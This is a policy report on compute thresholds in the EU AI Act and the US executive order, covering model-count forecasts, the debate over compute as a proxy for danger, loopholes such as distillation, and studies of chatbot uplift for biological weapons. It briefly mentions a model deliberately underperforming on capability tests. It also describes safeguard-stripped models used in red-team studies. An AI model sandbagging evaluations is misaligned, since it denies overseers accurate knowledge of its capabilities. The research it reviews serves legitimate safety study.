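Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI estimated how fast the number of models would grow. They forecast the total compute available for AI and then divided it among models of different sizes.

Kumar and Manning combined two growth rates for total training compute. In Epoch AI's data for 2017–2023, it grew 6.3-fold a year. Romeo Dean forecast growth of 3.4-fold a year, based on the supply of chips, their efficiency and the share devoted to AI developers' work. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, a choice they call subjective, which produces a median of about 4.1-fold.

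Next, they assumed developers would use 40 percent of the compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments and running models for users.

They divided the training compute among models using a pattern in the historical data. Each year, about 90 percent of the compute went to models within a factor of ten of that year's largest, and most of the rest went to models in the next factor of ten down. The largest model's share varied much more, so they let it range from 5 to 50 percent. Their simulation then drew models at random from each size band until the models had used up that band's compute, and they ran it 1,000 times. The table gives the medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

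| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

In the median projection, 32 new models cross the European threshold in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The number of new models rises each year, but the total grows by a smaller percentage.

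When Kumar and Manning ran their method on 2020–2023, all the observed counts fell within the 90 percent intervals. This is a modest test, because they had fitted the method to data from those years. The result for 2024, which they had not used for fitting, is more encouraging. The median estimate was 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 24, though the method was given the size of that year's largest model. Several of the main assumptions rest on only about six yearly data points.

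The models in the forecast also differ slightly from those the Act covers. The forecast includes models that developers offer only outside the EU, such as some Chinese ones, and image and video generators that may not qualify as general-purpose. It leaves out models that other companies have substantially modified, though those companies could also fall under the Act. Epoch AI's list includes only notable models, so it misses some, though probably few of the largest. The forecast is a better guide to how fast the Commission's workload could grow than to how many providers will have to notify the Commission.

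### Thresholds that move with the largest model

The last column of the table barely changes because its threshold rises with the frontier. Kumar and Manning call this a "frontier-connected threshold". For example, a regulator might cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model to date.

Suppose that in one year the largest training run uses 20 units of compute and 14 others use between 2 and 20 units each. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run covers all 15. If every run is four times as large the next year, the threshold rises from 2 units to 8 and still covers 15 models. A threshold fixed at 2 units would cover those 15 and also every model that now uses between 2 and 8 units. The number of models under a moving threshold therefore depends on how many developers can compete near the top, and hardly at all on the industry's total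 compute.

A stable number of models helps a regulator plan its staffing. A moving threshold also fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. In its 2024 explanation, the Commission added that the class could change over time because society may adapt to increasingly capable models.

If the threshold were set relative to the frontier, new models could escape the strict duties merely because a competitor had trained something larger. A model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as able to do so after a competitor's release. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold would also make it harder for companies to know their obligations in advance,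 since their competitors often keep their training compute secret. Article 51 lets the Commission "amend" the threshold, but does not make clear whether it could replace the number with a formula.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept the 10^25 threshold and added a much lower one for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A draft had suggested 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), and the final version uses 10^23. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* notes that this lower presumption is not in the Act. The Commission can revise its own guidelines without a delegated act, so it can change this figure more easily than the 10^25 threshold.

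Pressure to revise the main threshold was already building. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that, as of the end of July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Hacker had wanted the figure lowered. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, set out arguments for both raising and lowering it after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a strong model could need comparatively little compute.

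The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues that proposes a framework for defining, measuring and updating the threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls it the most technically detailed defence of the EU's approach, but notes that it covers only training and leaves open how to regulate the compute that models use after release.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to rules on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). That makes the numerical threshold more important, because designation is the Act's main way to address a dangerous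 model that falls below it. By April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 operations in the coming months.

The EU amended the Act that summer but did not change the compute threshold. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July meant to simplify the rules, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, added two prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The official text of Article 51, updated to 27 July 2026, still has the 10^25 figure and shows no amendment, and Ansari listed the threshold as in force in September.

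The threshold no longer covers only the most advanced models. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the leading models had reached about 260 times the threshold by the spring of 2026. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would by then have been about 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to evaluate models itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that week (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above the threshold, or about two for each member of the unit, though some of those models will fall outside the Act.

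## Whether training compute is a good proxy for danger

Both thresholds are based on the assumption that a model trained with more compute is more likely to be dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds as a way of choosing which models to examine. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler first published their paper in May, Hooker's essay followed on 8 July, and Heim and Koessler replied to it in a revised version in August.

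### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, value compute mainly for its practical advantages. Developers know how much they will use before training starts, so a rule can require good security during training, and cloud providers can verify the amount from the use of their chips. Cheating is also difficult, because with a given training method, less compute produces a less capable model. But a company may be able to avoid a benchmark-based rule by lowering its model's score while keeping the capability. Because large training runs are expensive, a high compute threshold also exempts universities and small firms.

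Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its average prediction error), lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. None of these links is perfect, and the errors add up. As an invented example, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The last link also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks. For this reason, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

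They therefore want a threshold to decide only which models get a closer look. Companies with models above it would notify the regulator, test the models and assess the risks, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. A few precautions, such as security against theft, could apply from the start, as long as companies could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary. Other fields use crude filters in this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of their content.

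Heim and Koessler also rate eleven possible measures, including training compute. They rate its correlation with risk as only "medium", below that of capability evaluations and direct estimates of risk. But it is the only one they rate "high" for ease of measurement, difficulty of circumvention and outside verification together. These ratings are their own first-pass judgements.

The harm a crude threshold can do depends on the duties it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that when a threshold only triggers registration, the worst a mistake can do is make some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. Rules that restrict how companies release a model would need a careful weighing of costs and benefits. By this reasoning, the US reporting rule needed less evidence than the EU's duties do.

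### Hooker's case against

In her essay, Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing too quickly for a fixed number to capture. Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. Cohere published a summary of the essay's arguments for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

Much of the evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

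These comparisons count parameters, which exaggerates the difference in compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama-3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute, and it performed better. The example still supports Hooker's point, but both models are well below 10^25, so it does not show that either legal threshold misclassified a model.

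Hooker attributes such results to changes that add few or no training operations, such as removing duplicates and poor material from the training data, teaching a finished model to follow instructions, or connecting it to a search engine. A longer context window lets a user supply whole books with a question. If those books contain sensitive biological data, the original training compute is a poor guide to what the system can do.

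A regulator setting a threshold also needs to know what models will be able to do with a given amount of compute, and particular skills are much harder to predict than loss. Hooker notes that researchers often fit scaling laws, formulas that relate compute to performance, to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training one. Some skills are more predictable. Performance at writing code, for example, has followed a fairly regular curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Nobody had a comparable curve for most dangerous skills, and regulators had not specified which skills they were worried about.

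Deciding which operations to count is difficult as well. Several developers may train the same model in turn, and a product may pass each request through several models, none of them large. The laws did not explain how to add up the compute in these cases. A single limit also treats different kinds of model unequally, because a model that serves many languages needs more compute than one that serves only English.

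Hooker's best test case is the US order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because models had crossed it. One of them, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without seeming notably riskier than earlier biological models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether thresholds suit biological models, for which there is little research on scaling.

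Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defense of thresholds, concedes that small models sometimes outperform larger ones, but observes that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If a dangerous ability appears first in the largest models, a threshold can alert officials to it, but thresholds are much less useful against the smaller models that acquire the same ability a year or two later.

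### What 10^26 operations in 2023 would take now

Better algorithms let later models match earlier ones with less training compute, so a model can fall below a regulatory threshold even if its developer isn't trying to evade the rule. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so a method that needs 30 percent fewer of each cuts compute by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

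*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that algorithmic improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Another way of fitting the same data gave 8.6 months.

Suppose the rate is one halving every 8 months, and take a capability that required 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed the order. By December 2026, 38 months have passed:

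- 38 ÷ 8 = 4.75 halvings
- 2^4.75 ≈ 27
- 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24, or about 4 × 10^24 operations

| Time to halve | Halvings in 38 months | Operations needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 8.4 | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 4.75 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 8.4 months | 4.5 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 14.3 months | 2.7 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

At the 8-month rate, a developer could have matched the 2023 model from about January 2026 using less compute than the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. At the slowest rate in the table, matching it would still take more than the threshold. The results from the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of about 55, so the calculation is too imprecise for setting a new threshold to one significant figure.

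The calculation also assumes that an average rate estimated by early 2024 has continued, that it holds for the largest models, and that it applies to dangerous skills as well as predicting text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a more direct method, looking for newer models that match the measured capabilities of older ones with less compute. It had too little data to determine whether algorithms improve faster or slower at larger scales, which a regulator concerned with 10^26 operations would most need to know.

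New data from OpenAI suggest that pretraining loss may have begun to fall faster. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that models give to the correct next piece of text now rises by about 17 percent a year on average, compared with about 2 percent before.

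This does not mean that the halving time has become seven times shorter, because loss falls with more compute as well as with better algorithms, and a series of losses cannot separate the two. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research along with much more compute, which would make the drop partly a one-off. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports two further doubts: OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, and its test sample was small. The data are a reason to re-estimate the rate, but they are not enough to calculate a new one.

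Even knowing the precise rate of algorithmic progress would not settle where to set a threshold. Heim and Koessler write that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model. But better algorithms also let more small developers reach any given level of capability, so a lower threshold would burden companies regulators meant to leave alone. In December 2026, a threshold of 4 × 10^24 would cover many more models than the dozens already above 10^25. If society has become better at defending itself by then, some of those models may also be less dangerous than equally capable models were in 2023.

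### Ways to gain capability without crossing the line

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine techniques that developers could use to stay below a compute threshold. They support thresholds and want to make them harder to evade. Their estimates of how much compute these techniques save are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

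Because Biden's order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, and argued that it had never crossed the 10^26 threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. This would have affected almost nobody in 2024, when Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning's usual share at around 1 percent and the highest they knew of at about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model.

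Counting every operation would not solve the problem either. According to a December 2023 paper that both sides cite, improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its original training compute by 5 to 20. If a developer gets such a gain with 1 percent more compute, the total barely changes. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten, and testing the model with the improvements rather than without them.

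In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 operations might perform like a model trained from scratch with 5 × 10^25, five times the EU threshold. Neither the US order nor the EU AI Act made clear whether the teacher's training compute counts toward the student's total when the teacher is itself below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take the saving into account, in effect treating the student as the larger model.

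This fix requires regulators to know where the training data came from, which is harder to check than chip use. The EU has another way to reach such a model because, as Harned notes, the AI Act also allows a finding of high-impact capabilities based on benchmarks and other technical tools. But someone has to notice the student model and test it, whereas a compute threshold was meant to bring models to the regulator's attention automatically.

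A developer can expand an existing model by adding parameters and then continuing to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train a model from scratch. With a 76 percent saving, a developer could use just under 10^25 operations to get the equivalent of a model trained from scratch with 4 × 10^25.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, also takes compute. Users can increase the amount by asking for many answers and keeping the best, or by letting the model reason at length before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26.

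Extra inference adds to the cost of every answer, so it is expensive for a company serving millions of people. Someone who needs only a few answers to build a weapon might be able to afford it. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that the gains from extra inference level off unless researchers find ways to use it. A model as strong as GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the normal amount.

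In a September 2026 review of the EU AI Act, Biden's order and the UK's emerging code of practice, Ansari finds that none of them imposes any duty based on inference compute. Adding one is difficult because the amount of inference compute depends on how people use a model after release, so the same model could be above a combined threshold for training and inference for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggests that legislators might keep the 10^26 threshold for pre-training and add a second, smaller one for some other systems, but he still sees a serious challenge for regulation based on compute thresholds.

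The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds themselves encourage developers to economise on compute. This is true, but the effect is probably small for most companies. They already save millions of dollars by using less compute, so the legal incentive would matter mainly to a developer just above the threshold.

### Which objections were new

Defenders of thresholds made most of the general objections before Hooker did. Microsoft published its warning in May 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues published theirs in July, with Hooker as a co-author. Villalobos helped write the December 2023 paper on gains after pre-training. The admissions in Heim and Koessler's revised paper are weaker evidence of who raised the objections first, because the two had read Hooker's essay by then.

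Hooker added a detailed account of how developers could manipulate the compute count, evidence from the biological threshold, and a proposal for thresholds that adjust automatically. Pistillo and Villalobos added an analysis of specific legal texts and an estimate of the saving from each technique.

Heim and Koessler say that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about the role of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. They have a point, because Hooker argues that compute should never be the only indicator of risk, but the US order required only reports, and the EU lets companies contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate smaller models. Hooker's demand for a reason to choose 10^25 or 10^26 is much harder to dismiss. Heim and Koessler don't give one and acknowledge great uncertainty about how risky models are at any given level of compute.

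The defenders' forecast has also held up poorly in one respect. Heim and Koessler expected that improvements after pre-training would not let a model "leapfrog" others pre-trained with far more compute, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. In September 2024, a month after their revision, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, trained through reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

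*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pre-training loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training. Before o1 appeared, Hooker had already pointed out that the rules did not cover reasoning at the time of use.

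These results also count against Heim and Koessler's advice to measure only pre-training compute. They considered later stages too small to matter and impractical to track. The EU's decision to count all training before release looks better now, especially for developers that spend heavily on reinforcement learning. But neither way of counting would have shown how much o3 gained per operation. The two-stage design they recommend handles this better, because the first filter does not need to rank the models it selects and can pass both GPT-4o and o3 on to tests that can distinguish them.

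### What could replace a fixed threshold

Capability tests measure something closer to danger, which is what Governor Newsom wanted when he vetoed SB 1047. But they come too late to govern training, sometimes miss abilities, and can be manipulated. Heim and Koessler note that a company could choose favourable tests, or a model could deliberately underperform. Testing every model would also cost far more than filtering by compute first.

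Pre-training loss has become a serious alternative to training compute since the two largest US developers published their own figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes using it to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Companies would commit not to pass an agreed limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives the company's own loss figures and weighs the advantages and drawbacks of such limits.

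Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. As Kaplan points out, it does not capture reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as nearly equal. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic also worries that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Developers also use different data and split text differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. In 2024, Heim and Koessler had already rated loss as somewhat better than compute at tracking risk, but unavailable before training and harder for outsiders to verify.

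A relative threshold would move with the industry, which would keep some current models under scrutiny and spare legislators from constantly revising a number. Hooker proposes that regulators examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that worry them. The EU's poverty line is also relative, set at 60 percent of median income.

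Regulating the top 5 percent of models on an index requires more data collection, because the regulator also needs information on the other 95 percent. Someone also has to decide how much each measure in the index counts. The regulator's workload could grow with the number of models, from 10 out of 200 to 20 out of 400. A company could also release a batch of weak models to push a strong one out of the top group. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run avoids that problem, but a model could still escape scrutiny when a competitor trains a bigger one.

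Regulating companies by size or spending would target the developer rather than the model. Fine-tuning, distillation and heavy inference do not change a company's revenue, so a company could no longer escape the rules by using them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already take this approach in part, through their revenue tests.

A revenue test misses well-funded start-ups with few sales and small firms that distil a powerful model. It could also burden a large retailer or bank whose AI is harmless, unless the law adds a second test to identify companies working on the most capable models. A test based on total spending on AI research would catch the start-ups, but regulators would have to inspect accounts and decide which salaries, chips and subsidiaries to include. Regulators could not use either test to determine which of a company's models to examine.

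A fixed limit on the cost of a single training run would become outdated faster than a limit on compute. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that AI chips' computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 2.8-fold in 38 months. Combined with the 27-fold saving from better algorithms, that cuts the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of about 76. On those assumptions, a capability that cost $70 million in October 2023, their figure for 10^26 operations, would cost a little under $1 million in December 2026.

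## Early studies of AI and biological weapons

Compute thresholds are an indirect way of finding dangerous models. In 2023, policymakers in Washington were especially worried that chatbots would help people without scientific training make biological weapons. Sam Altman mentioned biological agents at the Senate hearing in May, and within a month researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the results of a class exercise testing whether chatbots could do this.

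### A classroom exercise and a hackathon

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which students and instructors without a scientific background spent an hour asking GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and other chatbots how someone could obtain a virus able to start a pandemic. They worked in three groups of three or four. All the groups could also use search engines, and there was no comparison group limited to search engines alone. The chatbots suggested viruses, pointed to published methods and seldom refused. The study's data were the groups' own reports at the end of the hour.

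Soice and colleagues concluded in their abstract that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents. They were more careful in the rest of the paper, conceding that chatbots could not yet reliably lead a non-expert to a new pandemic. In the methods section, they described the work as a "qualitative classroom exercise" rather than a rigorous set of experiments. The participants had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics earlier in the course. Soice and colleagues still recommended that outside specialists test every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it.

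In late October, many of the same researchers published a second paper, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 17 people for a hackathon, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants played terrorists seeking a historical pandemic virus and put openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama-2-70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. One was Meta's own version, and the other was a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned, for about $200, to stop refusing.

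Meta's version almost always refused the requests, while the altered copy nearly always tried to help. Nobody collected all the information on the researchers' checklist in one to three hours, though one person came very close. Because every participant had both versions and could search the web, the hackathon measured the effect of removing a model's safeguards, but not how much the model added to a search engine.

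### From a preprint to Congress and the White House

Six weeks after the MIT preprint, on 18 July 2023, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and biosecurity. The bills would direct the health department to assess the risks that AI poses to public health, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023). The Tampa Free Press report on the bills, *North Carolina, Massachusetts Lawmakers Intro Bill To Address Biological, Chemical Weapons AI Threats*, cited the classroom exercise. On 21 July, seven AI companies made their voluntary commitments, and the White House named biosecurity among the risks that the companies' pre-release testing should guard against.

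On 25 July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon involve knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and let many more people carry out large attacks, according to Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

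Anthropic had its own evidence, but outsiders could not examine most of it. The company had hired a team led by Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, to test its models with several dozen questions about the stages of making a weapon. Casagrande later gave senators a summary of what the team could share publicly. The secrecy was justified, since a full account might help an attacker, but it also meant that the small MIT exercise had more public influence than its design justified.

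Later accounts of the exercise left out some of its caveats. The Heinrich Böll Foundation wrote in *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers* that students "showed they could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour". No student designed an outbreak, and Soice and colleagues had explicitly said that chatbots could not take a non-expert that far in an hour.

### The threshold for biological models

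President Biden signed the executive order less than five months after the preprint. The order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, which was a thousandth of the general threshold.

The chatbot studies offer almost no support for this lower figure, because it applies to models trained on sequences, which help researchers predict or design molecules. Neither MIT paper tested one of these design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) treats the two kinds of model separately. Chatbots might give more people access to existing knowledge, while design tools might let skilled people make something new.

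The order's thresholds would also have missed the models that the MIT researchers did test. Training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the general threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta reported 1.7 million chip-hours for Llama-2-70B, or roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of that threshold. The lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, which excluded both.

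Officials do not appear to have published a reason for setting the threshold at 10^23. Sara Hooker gave the example of xTrimoPGLM, a model that exceeded the threshold without any obvious added risk. This is only weak evidence against the threshold, because nobody had run a capability evaluation that could have revealed a difference. Specialists who took the risk seriously also had doubts about the order. Nine days after Biden signed it, Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked Congress to commission a rapid assessment of whether the order would adequately address the gravest biological risks.

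### Open weights

Gopal and colleagues proposed that developers who release a model's weights, or fail to secure them, be liable for any catastrophe the model contributes to, whoever causes it. Developers would have to carry insurance, as the owners of nuclear power plants do. The proposal came while EU governments were arguing over how far the AI Act should exempt open-source models.

A case for restricting weights on these grounds needs to show both that people can cheaply strip out a model's safeguards once they have its weights and that the stripped model makes an attack materially easier than a search engine does. The hackathon showed the first convincingly but could not show the second. In *Public Weights?*, jefftk (2023), a colleague of several of the researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, liked much of the paper but thought its intended message was unsettled.

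Gopal and colleagues accepted that the models of the day were arguably not yet too dangerous to release, but predicted from past improvement that future models would be. In July 2024, however, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which the order had assigned to study the question, found too little evidence to justify restricting open models and recommended monitoring them instead.

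### The missing comparison group

If six out of ten people find a crucial piece of information with a chatbot, the chatbot has provided no uplift if six out of ten also find it with a search engine, but a large uplift if only one in ten does. The Soice and Gopal studies measured only the success rate with a chatbot, so critics could fairly object that they had not measured uplift.

Anyone drafting policy in autumn 2023 could have known that the decisive comparison was missing. In a paper released the same month as the MIT preprint, Sandbrink called it an open question whether existing models taught dangerous topics better than search engines. In RAND's preliminary report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) found that models could generate concerning text but left the practical effect on an attack to future research.

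Gopal and colleagues replied to the objection in their paper. They argued that models make it quicker and easier to understand a complex subject and judge whether a plan is feasible, and that people act differently when something looks easy. They did not claim that models provide information people cannot get elsewhere. Their argument is plausible, and will be familiar to people who have used a chatbot to learn a subject. But testing whether models make the work quicker and easier requires a comparison group that works without them.

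*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a late-2024 review that Hooker co-wrote, judged the research immature and often speculative or limited in its methods and transparency. It concluded from the available studies that current models posed no immediate biological risk and that researchers needed better ways to study future models.

### What the controlled tests could detect

Two studies from January 2024 included the comparison: the final report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Both tested planning and research on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory.

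| Trial | Participants | Work | Models | Result with AI, against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three, 4 of them internet-only | Attack plans, over seven weeks | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | 3.30 against 3.52 on a 9-point scale |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students | Five written tasks, in up to five hours | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points (experts) and 0.25 (students) on a 10-point scale |
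| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2 against 6.6 percent completed the core tasks |

RAND's teams played groups such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction, and eight experts scored their plans for biological and operational feasibility. Teams with a model scored slightly lower, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64 percent of the time if the models made no difference. No plan scored high enough to be considered workable. RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the day. RAND's own president and one of its scientists had urged the government to adopt the reporting rule.

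However, the study had only four internet-only teams, so it could have missed a sizable effect. The published figures imply a 95 percent range from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. One of the two models also refused many questions, so its teams used Google instead. RAND added a team skilled at getting around safeguards, and it earned the highest score. But fewer experts marked its plan, and based on the chat logs, the score appeared to be due more to careful reading of scientific papers than to the model.

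To avoid refusals, OpenAI gave the 25 experts in the AI group a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. Accuracy and completeness rose in both cohorts, but the increases were not statistically significant. OpenAI compared five measures across five tasks and two cohorts, and a researcher who makes many comparisons will find some apparent effects by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff for significance by the number of comparisons, so with 50 comparisons a cutoff of 5 percent becomes 0.1 percent. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone.

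The correction reduces the risk of false alarms, but OpenAI itself pointed out that in tests of dangerous capabilities, missing a real danger may do far more harm. It also said that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024) likewise wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same score differences in both studies could have been significant with many more participants. Walsh also thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions, because they had tested whether people could plan or find information, not whether anyone could make a weapon.

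The studies suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to biological attacks. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material was already easy to find online, yet such attacks remain rare. RAND counted 36 among nearly 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. If the hard part is laboratory skill, a written test can't show whether, or how much, a chatbot helps with it.

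### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues studied that question in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters for dangerous content were off. The participants worked on harmless stand-ins for the steps of producing a virus, without guidance from staff, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

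Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The researchers had expected completion rates of around 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. With so few successes, the trial was largely inconclusive. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the plausible effect of AI ranged from cutting the completion rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6.

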